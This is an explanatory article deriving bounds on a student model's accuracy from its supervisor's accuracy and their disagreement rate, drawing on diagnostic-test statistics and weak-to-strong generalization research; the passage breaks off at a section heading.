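# What a supervisor's accuracy and a disagreement rate reveal about a student's accuracy

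## Why can the student not simply be scored?

A machine-learning system, the student, often learns from answers supplied by another person or model, its supervisor. Supervisors make mistakes, and their students may not reproduce all of their answers. Suppose a supervisor correctly answers 80% of a large collection of yes/no items. A student learns from those answers and then disagrees with the supervisor on 15% of further items of the same kind. If nobody has an answer key, how accurate is the student, and is it more accurate than its supervisor?

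Scoring the student against the supervisor's labels gives 85%, but that figure measures agreement, which can be higher or lower than accuracy. Suppose that out of every 100 items, the student disagrees with the supervisor on 12 that the supervisor got wrong and 3 that it got right. The student is then right on 89 items. If the 12 and 3 are swapped, it is right on only 71 but still scores 85%. A perfect student would score only 80%, because each of its 20 corrections would count as a mistake. A program that copied the supervisor would score 100% and still be wrong on 20% of items.

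Medicine has long faced this problem, because researchers usually have to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that is also fallible. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves such tests in the United States, says in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that a new test that is better than the old one will agree poorly with it, but so may a new test that is bad, and "there is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation." Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, adds that a study which treats the older test as perfect can never show that the new one is better. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, make the same criticism of AI benchmarks that treat human labels as the truth.

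Agreement with an imperfect test can also overstate accuracy, because a comparison counts an infection that both tests miss as a success. In the study behind the US emergency authorisation of a widely used rapid COVID-19 test, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test had found. But PCR misses infections too. Assuming that PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimates that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

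### Training a strong student on weak labels

In AI, the question matters most for weak-to-strong training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on true labels to serve as a ceiling. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student 88% and the ceiling 96%, the performance gap recovered is one half.

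The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. The typical figure was closer to a tenth for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

All of these figures require the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues could compute it because they had picked tasks with answer keys and kept the keys out of the student's training. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student scored highest against the true labels recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it scored highest against the supervisor's labels. Only the second method is possible without an answer key, and there will be no key for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Their example is a model that writes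 a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. It would still be easy to count how often the student and its supervisor give different labels.

### Five outcomes and two identities

Each item falls into one of five cases. The last two columns of the table give the share of items in each case for the 89% and 71% students from the opening example.

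| Outcome | Supervisor | Student | Labels | Share of items | 89% student | 71% student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | same | a − e | 77% | 68% |
| Correction | wrong | right | different | c | 12% | 3% |
| New error | right | wrong | different | e | 3% | 12% |
| Shared error | wrong | wrong | same | 1 − a − c − m | 8% | 17% |
| Differing error | wrong | wrong | different | m | 0% | 0% |

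Here a is the supervisor's accuracy, the share of items on which it gives the true label, and s is the student's accuracy. The disagreement rate d is the share of items on which the two give different labels. The rates of corrections, new errors and differing errors are c, e and m, respectively. A differing error needs at least three possible labels. A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so m = 0 for such items. On a chess puzzle, where the label is a move, the supervisor and student can easily choose different bad moves.

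The student is right on the items in the first two rows, and the labels differ in three of the five. Adding up the shares gives

s = a + c − e

d = c + e + m

By the first identity, the student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when corrections outnumber new errors. The second identity shows why the disagreement rate d does not determine whether this is so. On yes/no items, d is the sum of c and e, but the comparison depends on their difference. With more than two labels, d also includes m, which has no effect on s. The one easy case is d = 0, where c, e and m are all zero and the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor.

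The table also shows how far off a student's score is when it is marked by agreement with the supervisor. The agreement score, 1 − d, minus the student's accuracy, s, equals the share of shared errors minus the share of corrections. For the 89% student this is 8 − 12, so its score of 85% is four points too low. For the 71% student it is 17 − 3, so the same score is fourteen points too high.

### What it means for data to identify a quantity

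There are two reasons someone might not know s. The first is sampling error. A disagreement rate measured on 200 items is only approximate, and more items make it more accurate. The second is that the 89% student and the 71% student produce the same a and the same d, so even infinitely many items would not distinguish them. Statisticians call this second problem identification. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace the insistence on separating the two problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. The reasoning about identification below assumes a and d are known exactly.

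Basse and Bojinov define the identification region of a quantity as the set of all its values that are equally compatible with the observations. For a single share such as s, this set is usually an interval, so it is called the identified interval. If the set contains only one value, the quantity is point-identified.

An interval is sharp when nobody could narrow it without new data or new assumptions. As a formal test, *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) requires that, for every value in the set, some complete state of affairs has that value and would generate exactly the observed data. Here, a complete state of affairs is a filled-in column of the table. A student accuracy of 89% passes, since the column above it reproduces a = 80% and d = 15%. An accuracy of 97% fails because corrections would have to exceed new errors by 17 points when the two together make up only 15, which is impossible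 with non-negative shares. The interval from 0% to 100% is valid, since it must contain s, but it is far from sharp.

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, notes that loose bounds are often much easier to derive than tight ones and sometimes suffice for the question at hand, such as whether a policy did any harm. But they are less likely to reveal that an assumption is false. Molinari also describes how researchers in this branch of econometrics work. They first find what the data imply with as few assumptions as possible, then add assumptions one at a time and report how each changes the set of possible answers. They may end up with a single answer, although that is not the aim.

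According to *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026), researchers in causal inference sometimes change the quantity they are studying until they reach one that the data can determine. Reporting how often the student agrees with the supervisor, when the reader wanted the student's accuracy, seems to be an example of this.

Data refute an assumption when no state of affairs satisfies both. Suppose someone claims that the student in the opening example is flawless. The student would then correct every supervisor mistake and add no new errors, so d would have to be 20%. But d is 15%, so the claim is false, and we can show this without any true labels. Fitting the data is much weaker evidence for an assumption, because conflicting assumptions can fit equally well. The assumption that two thirds of the disagreements are corrections fits the data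 and point-identifies s at 85%. The assumption that one third are corrections also fits and gives 75%. Basse and Bojinov also distinguish assumptions that some possible data could refute from those compatible with anything one could observe, which will matter later.

### Where knowledge of the supervisor's accuracy comes from

It is odd to know the supervisor's accuracy, a, but not the student's, s. If the supervisor is known to be right on 80% of items, somebody presumably compared its labels with true ones. If those items still exist, running the student on them and counting its correct answers measures s directly, provided the true labels did not leak into its training. We need to infer s from disagreement only when the items are no longer available or when a was never based on items that the student could be given.

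In the simplest case, the supervisor's accuracy comes from an earlier audit. The audited items may no longer be usable for scoring the student, because the auditors kept the percentage but deleted the records, or because the student has since trained on the answers. Using the old figure assumes that the supervisor has not changed and that today's items resemble the audited ones. Suppose the supervisor gets 90% of easy items right and 60% of hard ones. An audit with two easy items for every hard one would give a figure of 80%, but if today's items are half easy and half hard, the supervisor's accuracy on them is 75%. Since s = a + c − e, using the old figure for a makes s five points too high for any given c and e. The FDA allows test makers to borrow accuracy figures from earlier evaluations in similar populations, but describes the circumstances as rare. It also warns that studies that leave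 out difficult cases give an overly optimistic picture.

The assumption that the audited items resemble the items of interest is harder to defend when a, the supervisor's accuracy, was measured on a different population. Obradović gives the example of a test whose performance researchers measured on patients with severe respiratory symptoms and then assumed would be the same when screening people with no symptoms. For supervisors of advanced AI, the difference could be systematic, because auditors can measure a only on items they can check, and the items of interest are the rest. If those items are also harder for the supervisor, as seems likely, the measured value of a is too high for them.

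Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. A patient's illness becomes obvious, or a biopsy or an autopsy settles the diagnosis, and over the years practitioners learn roughly how often the original test was right. If the student can be given those same cases, they can serve as an audit set. Often only the overall rate is still available. Relying on it assumes that the later outcome is itself correct, that it reflects the true state of the case when the supervisor labeled it, and that cases with a known outcome are typical of the rest. The 90% figure for PCR above came partly from this kind of evidence. One of the studies that Obradović draws on counted a negative PCR result as a miss if a symptomatic patient tested positive within the incubation period, which presumes that the patient was already infected at the first test. In another, laboratories retested the negative samples with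 three alternative PCR assays, and the study assumed that the retesting caught every false negative.

The last source uses no true labels. When several annotators label the same items, their rate of agreement gives some information about their accuracy. Xu and colleagues use it to calculate a ceiling on the annotators' average accuracy, assuming that being right is positively correlated between annotators. Estimating a itself requires a fuller statistical model of how the annotators err. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same pattern of agreement equally well and yield very different accuracies, so it recommends reporting the results of several. Xu and colleagues sensibly advise collecting a small number of true labels, where possible, to check their assumptions, but the student could then be scored on those same items.

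Obradović grants that this can look like a vicious circle, since measuring one reference test requires another, and that one a third. But the usual practice also relies on an assumed supervisor accuracy, because anyone who marks a student against its supervisor's labels as if they were the truth assumes that the supervisor is 100% accurate. The assumed figure does not have to be exact. If the supervisor's accuracy lies between 78% and 82%, one can work out the student's identified interval for each value in that range and keep every student accuracy that appears in at least one interval.

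## What range of student accuracies fits the two numbers?

Yes/no items are the simplest case. They have no differing errors (m = 0), so every disagreement is either a correction or a new error. The supervisor in the opening example is right on 80 of every 100 items. If a student disagrees with it on 15, the only unknown is how many of those 15 are corrections.

### Deriving the interval for two labels

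With m = 0, the identity d = c + e + m shortens to d = c + e, so e = d − c. Substituting this into s = a + c − e gives

s = a − d + 2c

The factor of 2 arises because the number of disagreements is fixed. One more correction means one fewer new error, so the student's score rises by two items.

The correction rate c has limits. Corrections are disagreements, so c is at most d. They occur only on items that the supervisor gets wrong, so c is also at most 1 − a. New errors occur only on items that the supervisor gets right, so d − c is at most a, which means that c is at least d − a. And c cannot be negative. Together,

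max(0, d − a) ≤ c ≤ min(d, 1 − a)

Statisticians call such limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They give the smallest and largest possible overlap between two events, given only how often each one occurs. Here the events are "the supervisor is wrong" and "the two labels differ". Obradović uses the same bounds for medical tests.

The student's accuracy is lowest when there are as few corrections as possible. If d is no larger than a, the number of corrections can be zero, which gives s = a − d. If d is larger than a, at least a fraction d − a of the items must be corrections, so the lowest possible s is a − d + 2(d − a) = d − a. In both cases, the minimum is |a − d|.

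The student's accuracy is highest when there are as many corrections as possible. If d is no larger than 1 − a, every disagreement can be a correction, and s = a + d. If d is larger than 1 − a, the supervisor's mistakes run out first. Then c stops at 1 − a, and s = a − d + 2(1 − a) = 2 − a − d. The expression 1 − |1 − a − d| covers both of these cases, so the whole interval is

|a − d| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |1 − a − d|

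The range's width is twice the difference between the largest and smallest possible c, which simplifies to 2 min(a, 1 − a, d, 1 − d).

For a = 0.80, the student's accuracy is between 65% and 95% if d = 0.15, and between 55% and 95% if d = 0.25. The upper ends match for different reasons. With 15% disagreement, the student reaches 95% if every disagreement corrects a supervisor mistake, which leaves it sharing five of the supervisor's 20 mistakes per 100 items. With 25% disagreement, it reaches 95% if it corrects all 20 mistakes. Its other five disagreements are then on items the supervisor got right, so they are new errors.

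The table shows how the interval changes with the disagreement rate when the supervisor is right on 80% of yes/no items.

| Disagreement rate | Lowest student accuracy | Highest student accuracy | Student compared with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | equal |
| 5% | 75% | 85% | better, equal or worse |
| 15% | 65% | 95% | better, equal or worse |
| 20% | 60% | 100% | better, equal or worse |
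| 25% | 55% | 95% | better, equal or worse |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | equal or worse |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | worse |
| 90% | 10% | 30% | worse |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | worse |

A student can be perfect only if it disagrees with the supervisor on exactly 20% of items, which is the supervisor's own error rate. The interval of possible student accuracies is 40 points wide for disagreement rates between 20% and 80%, and it narrows outside that range to a single value at 0% and at 100%. A student that never disagrees has the supervisor's 80% accuracy, while one that always disagrees is right only on the 20% of items the supervisor gets wrong.

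The interval also shrinks to a single value when a = 1, because s then equals the agreement score, 1 − d. It is widest, from 0% to 100%, when the supervisor is right half the time and the student disagrees with it half the time.

A medical example from Obradović can serve as a check on the formula above. An older test detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, and a newer test disagrees with it on 10% of patients. He finds that the newer test's success rates on the sick and on the healthy could be anywhere from 80% each to 100% each. With a = 0.90 and d = 0.10, the formula gives the same range for overall accuracy. Because the range extends both above and below the older test's 90%, the calculation shows only that the newer test may be better.

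### An answer key for every value in the interval

The derivation shows that the student's accuracy cannot lie outside the interval. For the interval to be sharp, every accuracy inside it must also be possible. The proof holds the predictions fixed and varies the answer key. Nobody has seen the true labels, so any answer key that gives the supervisor accuracy a is consistent with what is known. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) uses this approach to find exact bounds on the difference between two models. It reaches each end of the range by assigning the unseen labels in favour of one model.

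Suppose there are n items, and the supervisor and student disagree on D of them. To build an answer key with k corrections:

1. On k of the disputed items, make the student's label the true one. On the other D − k, make the supervisor's label the true one.
2. The supervisor now has D − k correct answers and needs an in total. So make the shared label true on an − (D − k) of the agreed items, and false on the rest.

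The student is right on k disputed items and on an − (D − k) agreed ones, which totals an − D + 2k. Dividing by n gives the formula s = a − d + 2c.

The recipe works whenever step 2 is possible, which requires an − (D − k) to be between 0 and n − D, the number of agreed items. So k must be at least D − an and at most n − an. These are the limits on c from the derivation, multiplied by n. Every value of k within them therefore has an answer key, whatever the predictions are.

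For example, if the supervisor is right on 16 of 20 items and the student disagrees with it on three, then a = 0.80 and d = 0.15.

| Corrections among the 3 disputed items | Shared label true, of the 17 agreed items | Supervisor's total | Student's total | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3 + 13 = 16 | 0 + 13 = 13 | 65% |
| 1 | 14 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 1 + 14 = 15 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 | 1 + 15 = 16 | 2 + 15 = 17 | 85% |
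| 3 | 16 | 0 + 16 = 16 | 3 + 16 = 19 | 95% |

The supervisor's and student's labels do not change from row to row, so someone who had only those labels and the 80% figure could not tell which row is true.

If the student disagrees on five of the 20 items instead, it gets 11 right (55%) with no corrections and 19 right (95%) with four. Five corrections are impossible because the supervisor got only four items wrong.

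With 20 items, the student's possible accuracies are ten points apart. If three of those items are disputed, the student cannot tie with the supervisor, because three items cannot split equally between corrections and new errors. With 200 items the possible accuracies are one point apart, and with more items the gaps become too small to matter, but the ends of the interval stay the same.

The interval does not show which row is most likely. There are 4,845 answer keys on which the supervisor scores 16 out of 20. The student scores lower than the supervisor on 4,420 of them and scores 19 on only 17. These counts would be strong evidence against the student if all the keys were equally likely, but that assumes the supervisor is no more likely to be wrong on a disputed item than on an undisputed one. The assumption is false if the student has learned anything that the supervisor does not know.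 A student accuracy at one end of the interval may be far-fetched, but showing this requires information besides a and d.

### The same result as two overlapping sets of errors

We can also understand the result by treating the supervisor's errors and the student's errors as two sets of items. On yes/no items, the two labels differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The disputed items are therefore those in exactly one of the sets, called the symmetric difference. We know the size of the supervisor's set, 1 − a, and the size of the symmetric difference, d, but the size of the student's set, 1 − s, also depends on how far the two sets overlap, which we don't know.

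Adding the sizes of the two sets counts each shared error twice and each disputed item once. Hence (1 − a) + (1 − s) = d + 2 P(both wrong), or

P(both wrong) = ((1 − a) + (1 − s) − d) / 2

For the student with 89% accuracy in the opening example, this is (20 + 11 − 15)/2 = 8%, and for the student with 71% accuracy, it is (20 + 29 − 15)/2 = 17%.

The identity comes up in research on majority votes, which combine the predictions of many classifiers. The vote is wrong when many members are wrong on the same example. In *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) prove that the vote's error rate is at most four times the average rate at which two randomly drawn members are both wrong. For two labels, they also prove an averaged form of the identity above, in which the both-wrong rate equals the average error rate minus half the average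 disagreement. They credit the formula to an earlier paper by Lacasse and colleagues, which stated it without proof.

The equation appeals to Masegosa and colleagues because disagreement can be measured on unlabeled data, which is usually plentiful, while a smaller labeled sample supplies the error rates. If nobody can score the student, the equation has two unknowns, 1 − s and P(both wrong). Solving for the student's accuracy gives s = 2 − a − d − 2 P(both wrong), so with a and d fixed, each extra percentage point of shared error lowers the student's accuracy by two points. For a = 0.80 and d = 0.15, shared errors could make up 5% to 20% of items, which again gives student accuracies from 95% down to 65%.

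One can also treat the share of items on which two sets of labels differ as the distance between them. The supervisor's labels, the student's labels and the true labels then form a triangle. The distance from the supervisor to the truth is 1 − a, from the supervisor to the student is d, and from the student to the truth is the student's error rate, 1 − s. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together, so the student's error rate is between |1 − a − d| and (1 − a) + d. The student's accuracy, s, is therefore between a − d and 1 − |1 − a − d|.

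*Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a version of this inequality that compares a classifier with the best one available. The classifier's error rate can exceed the best one's by at most the rate at which the two disagree, whatever kind of noise has corrupted the labels.

The triangle gives the correct upper bound for s, but its lower bound, a − d, is too low when d is larger than a. In that case a − d is negative, while the derivation above gave d − a. The higher bound follows from the labels being yes/no. Among three such labels for the same item, at least two must be the same, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. The three distances therefore add up to at most 2, and (1 − a) + (1 − s) + d ≤ 2 rearranges to s ≥ d − a.

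### When the two numbers can rank the student and the supervisor

Let q be the student's share of correct answers among the disagreements. On yes/no items c = qd and e = (1 − q)d, so the first identity becomes

s = a + d(2q − 1)

If d is 15% and the student is right on two thirds of the disputed items, it is five percentage points more accurate than its supervisor. If it is right on one third, it is five points less accurate. The student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when q, the share of disputed items it gets right, is above one half. But q is unobserved, because we need the true label to tell which of them is right.

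The items on which they agree don't affect this comparison, because each adds the same amount to both accuracy scores whatever its true label. The true labels of the disputed items alone would therefore settle the comparison, but not every measure has this property. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a ten-item example in which the true labels of all three disputed items are known and either classifier could still have the higher F1 score, a measure that gives no credit for correct negative answers.

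Suppose first that we know d but not a. In *Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers compare a family of 115 conventional classifiers with ones that use quantum states to measure how similar two items are. They prove that the gap in accuracy between two classifiers can be anything from −d to d, so if the two disagree at all, either could be the better one. The gap reaches one end of the range when one classifier's predictions are all correct, and the other end when the other's are.

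The range is still useful when d is small. In one of their tests, the nearest conventional classifier differed from the quantum one on a single item out of 500, so the quantum one could be at most 0.2 points better than the best conventional classifier. At the other extreme, the nearest conventional classifier differed on 8.8% of items, so the quantum one could have been up to 8.8 points better. The upper end of such a range should not be read as a forecast. When the researchers revealed the true labels, that quantum classifier was 6.6 points less accurate than the best conventional one.

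If the supervisor's accuracy a is 0.80 and the disagreement rate d is 0.15, the student's accuracy lies between 65% and 95%. The student could still be anywhere from 15 points less accurate than the supervisor to 15 points more accurate. Knowing a fixes the middle of the student's range, but it narrows the possible gap between the two only when d exceeds 1 − a or a. If d exceeds 1 − a, the supervisor makes too few mistakes for every disagreement to be a correction. If d exceeds a, the supervisor has too few correct answers for every disagreement to be a new error.

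When d exceeds 1 − a, the student's best possible accuracy is 2 − a − d. This falls below a when

d > 2(1 − a)

A student that disagrees with its supervisor more than twice as often as the supervisor is wrong must be less accurate than the supervisor. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the threshold is a 40% disagreement rate. Suppose the student disagrees on 45 of 100 items. At most 20 of those disagreements can be corrections, because the supervisor made only 20 mistakes. The other 25 or more are new errors, so the student can be right on at most 75 items.

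The two numbers prove that the student is better than the supervisor only if the student's lowest possible accuracy, |a − d|, is above a, which requires d > 2a. If the supervisor is right more than half the time, 2a is more than 100%, and no disagreement rate can be that high. So for any yes/no supervisor that does better than a coin flip, **the disagreement rate can prove that the student is worse but never that it is better**.

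The asymmetry arises because a supervisor with an accuracy above one half has fewer wrong answers than right ones. Each correction requires an item that the supervisor got wrong, and each new error requires one that it got right. If there are enough disagreements, there are too few wrong answers for corrections to make up half of them, so most have to be new errors. But there are always enough right answers for new errors to outnumber corrections.

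The situation reverses if the supervisor is usually wrong. Suppose it is right on 30% of yes/no items and the student disagrees with it on 70%. Of the 70 disagreements per 100 items, at most 30 can be new errors and at least 40 are corrections, so the student's accuracy is at least 40%. This proves that the student is better, but the proof isn't very useful, because anyone who knew that the supervisor was right on only 30% of items could reverse all of its answers and be right on 70%.

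The disagreement rate above which the student must be worse than its supervisor is 2% for a 99% supervisor, 10% for a 95% supervisor and 80% for a 60% supervisor. The test therefore has most power when the supervisor is nearly perfect and little when the supervisor is weak, which is the case that matters in weak-to-strong training. A student that has learned from its supervisor's labels also seems unlikely to disagree with them twice as often as they are wrong, unless training has gone badly wrong. In most cases of interest, then, a and d won't show whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor.

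If a is known only to within a range, a proof that the student is worse has to hold for every value in the range. For a supervisor accuracy between 78% and 82%, this requires a disagreement rate above 44%, the threshold for 78%. Treating the two models' accuracy ranges as separate can also overstate the gap between them. With d = 0.15, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 63% (if a = 78%) to 97% (if a = 82%). Comparing the student's lowest figure with the supervisor's highest suggests that the student could be 19 points worse, but those figures belong to different answer keys, and for any single key the gap is at most 15 points. Kuboyama makes the general point that both models are scored against the same unseen labels, and that bounding each model's score separately combines values that cannot occur together.

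### Related impossibility results

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers what one can conclude when neither party's accuracy is known. Two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, according to the paper, while complete agreement does not rule out any evaluation of the pair. Experts who always agree have the same accuracy, but it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

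By the triangle inequality, the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, d. If both parties must be right on at least 80% of items, a disagreement rate above 40% shows that at least one falls short, but not which one. If the supervisor is known to meet the standard, then the student does not.

Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using such contradictions as alarms for AI systems that grade other AI systems. The alarm goes off if no answer key would allow all the graders to meet a chosen standard. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) describe an earlier version for two labels in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. They stress that the alarm can prove that at least one classifier is malfunctioning, but can never prove that all of them work. Classifiers that fail in the same way produce the same pattern of agreement as classifiers that succeed. Their result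 concerns a minimum standard rather than a ranking, but the same obstacle prevents us from using a and d to prove that the student is more accurate than the supervisor.

Theoretical guarantees for students can have a similar problem. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine an earlier error bound for a student trained to match imperfect labels as closely as possible. In their example, the student's error rate on the labeled items is at most 4α(1 − α), where α is the error rate of the labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the bound guarantees only that the student is wrong on at most 64% of the items. Unless at least three quarters of the labels are wrong, the bound is higher than the labels' own error rate. Lang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the bound not depending on the type of student or the details of its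 training.

The lower end of the interval from a and d has the same weakness. If d is no larger than a, s must be at least a − d. This guaranteed accuracy is highest at d = 0, where the student is a copy of its supervisor, but a student cannot improve on its supervisor without disagreeing with it. So if d is also no larger than 1 − a, training the student to agree more closely raises the guaranteed accuracy but lowers the largest possible improvement.

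Certifying that a student is better than its supervisor without true labels requires a further assumption. Xu and colleagues offer such a certificate for models that learn from human annotators. One of their assumptions is that, on items where the reference labels are wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For a yes/no supervisor with 20 mistakes per 100 items, this means that the student corrects more than ten of them. If the student disagrees on 15 items, its accuracy is then above 85%, compared with the supervisor's 80%. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, since the 71% student, which corrects only three of the 20 mistakes, has the same a and d.

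### Three or more labels

With three or more labels, the rate of differing errors, m, can be above zero. New errors can occur only on items the supervisor got right, so e is still at most a. Corrections and differing errors can occur only on items it got wrong, so c + m is at most 1 − a. The student's accuracy is still s = a + c − e.

The student's highest possible accuracy is still 1 − |1 − a − d|, which is the smaller of a + d and 2 − a − d. It occurs when m = 0, because a differing error uses up one of the supervisor's mistakes without giving the student a correct answer.

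In the worst case, as many disagreements as possible are new errors. If d is no larger than a, they can all be new errors, and the student's accuracy is a − d, as with two labels. If d is larger than a, the supervisor's correct answers run out, and the remaining disagreements fall on items that it got wrong. On a yes/no item, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one. On a chess puzzle, the student can replace one bad move with another. It can therefore be wrong on every item, and the lower end is 0. For three or more labels, the interval is

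max(0, a − d) ≤ s ≤ min(a + d, 2 − a − d)

So having more than two labels changes the lower end only when d exceeds a. If the supervisor is 80% accurate and the disagreement rate is 15%, the student's accuracy is between 65% and 95%, whether there are two labels or twenty. If the disagreement rate is 90% instead, the range is 10% to 30% for two labels and 0% to 30% for more.

The interval is sharp for the same reason as before, except that the answer key may now give a disputed item a label that neither the supervisor nor the student chose. In the 20-item example, the student can now get any whole-number score from 13 to 19, including some that were impossible before. For example, with one correction, one new error and one differing error, the student scores 16, the same as the supervisor.

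With more than two possible labels, all three labels for an item can be different, so the rule that at most two of the three pairs can differ no longer holds. The only remaining constraints are the ordinary triangle inequality and the fact that no accuracy is below zero. The share of items on which the student and supervisor are both wrong becomes ((1 − a) + (1 − s) − d + m)/2, where m is the share on which they are both wrong and disagree.

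With three or more labels, the disagreement rate can never prove that the student is more accurate than the supervisor, because the lower end of the student's range, max(0, a − d), never exceeds a. With yes/no items, it can prove this when the supervisor is usually wrong. For example, a student that disagrees with a 30% supervisor on 70% of items must be right on at least 40% of yes/no items, but on chess puzzles its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. The disagreement rate can still prove that the student is worse, because that proof depends only on the upper end of the range. For both chess moves and yes/no answers, a disagreement rate above 2(1 − a) proves that the student is less accurate than the supervisor.

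The rule that the student is more accurate than the supervisor when q exceeds one half also needs changing when there are more than two labels. With two labels, the supervisor is right on every disputed item that the student gets wrong. With more labels, both may be wrong, so the student is more accurate when c exceeds e, meaning that it is right on more of the disputed items than the supervisor is. Being right on more than half of them is enough but no longer necessary.

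Suppose a supervisor and a student choose different moves on 30 of 100 chess puzzles. The student is right on nine of the 30, the supervisor is right on six, and both are wrong on the other 15. The student is three points ahead overall, but the two-label formula would put it 12 points behind because q is only nine of 30, or 30%.

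## Does more detailed data narrow the range without new assumptions?

If we know only that the supervisor is right 80% of the time, even a complete list of the supervisor's and student's labels does not narrow the range. The answer keys used to prove the interval sharp cover every possible number of corrections without changing any of the labels. Knowing that the student mostly changes "yes" to "no", or that the disagreements cluster on difficult items, therefore doesn't help. To narrow the range, we also need to know where the supervisor's mistakes are, such as how many of its "yes" answers are wrong or how often it errs on difficult items. An audit that recorded more than a single percentage can provide this information, and using it requires no assumption about how the student's errors relate to the supervisor's.

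### Supervisors that err in one direction

A yes/no medical test has a sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and a specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. A supervisor that gives yes/no labels also has a sensitivity and a specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both for language models that judge whether an answer is correct, using a calibration set that humans have also judged.

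Proposition 1 in Obradović's paper gives the exact range of sensitivities and specificities that the student could have when we know the supervisor's sensitivity, a₁, and specificity, a₀, and have both sets of labels. In the medical example from the previous section, the older test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Out of every 100 patients, 45 test positive on both tests, 45 negative on both, five positive only on the older test and five positive only on the newer one.

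The calculation starts by finding how many patients are sick. If p is the share who are sick, the older test gives a positive result to a share r = a₁p + (1 − a₀)(1 − p) of all patients, made up of detected cases and false alarms. Rearranging gives

p = (r + a₀ − 1) / (a₁ + a₀ − 1)

Here r is 0.5, so p is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Therefore, 45 of the older test's 50 positive results and 45 of its 50 negative results are correct.

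The newer test agrees with 45 of the older test's positive results. Only five of the older test's positives are wrong, so between 40 and 45 of these patients are sick. The newer test also gives a positive result to five patients whom the older test cleared. The older test missed five sick patients, so anywhere from none to all of these five could be sick. Obradović proves that any possible number of sick patients detected among the older test's positives can occur with any possible number detected among its negatives. The newer test therefore detects between 40 and 50 of the 50 sick patients.

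The newer test's specificity then follows from its sensitivity. The test gives 50 positive results. If x of them go to sick patients, the other 50 − x are false alarms, which leaves x of the 50 healthy patients with a correct negative result. Sensitivity and specificity therefore both equal x/50, and the possible pairs lie on a straight line from 80% for both to 100% for both. With other numbers the slope changes, but the two always rise together, because the number of positive results is fixed and each additional one that goes to a sick patient means one fewer false alarm. A sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 100% is impossible here, although each figure is possible on its own.

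Overall, the newer test is right for 2x of the 100 patients, which gives the same 80% to 100% as the simple interval. The extra detail makes no difference because exactly five positive and five negative results are wrong and the newer test reverses five of each, so all ten disagreements can still be corrections.

For overall accuracy, Obradović's result is equivalent to applying the two-label interval separately to the items the supervisor labels "yes" and those it labels "no". Let R₁ and W₁ be the shares of all items on which the supervisor says "yes" and is right or wrong, and let d₁ be the share on which the student changes a "yes" to a "no". Let R₀, W₀ and d₀ be the corresponding shares for the supervisor's "no" answers. Then

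|R₁ − d₁| + |R₀ − d₀| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |W₁ − d₁| − |W₀ − d₀|

The upper end is lower than the one calculated from a and d alone only if, for one kind of answer, the student changes more answers than are wrong and, for the other kind, fewer than are wrong. The lower end rises under the same condition with "right" in place of "wrong".

More detailed data can narrow the range considerably. Suppose a code reviewer reports a bug only after reproducing it, so it never gives a false positive. It reports bugs in 30 of 100 programs, but 20 of the 70 it passes also have bugs, so its accuracy is 80%. If a student disagrees with the reviewer on 15 programs, all of which the reviewer reported as buggy, then every disagreement is a new error and the student's accuracy is exactly 65%. The table shows how the result changes when the same 15 disagreements are divided differently between programs the reviewer reported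 and programs it passed.

| "Bug" changed to "no bug" | "No bug" changed to "bug" | Possible student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 65% to 95% |
| 5 | 10 | 65% to 85% |
| 10 | 5 | 65% to 75% |
| 15 | 0 | 65% |

In the last two rows, the student must be less accurate than the reviewer. With only a and d, we could prove this only if the disagreement rate were above 40%. But when all 15 disagreements are new bug reports, as we would expect if the student were finding bugs the reviewer missed, the range is as wide as before.

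### An exception that can prove the student better

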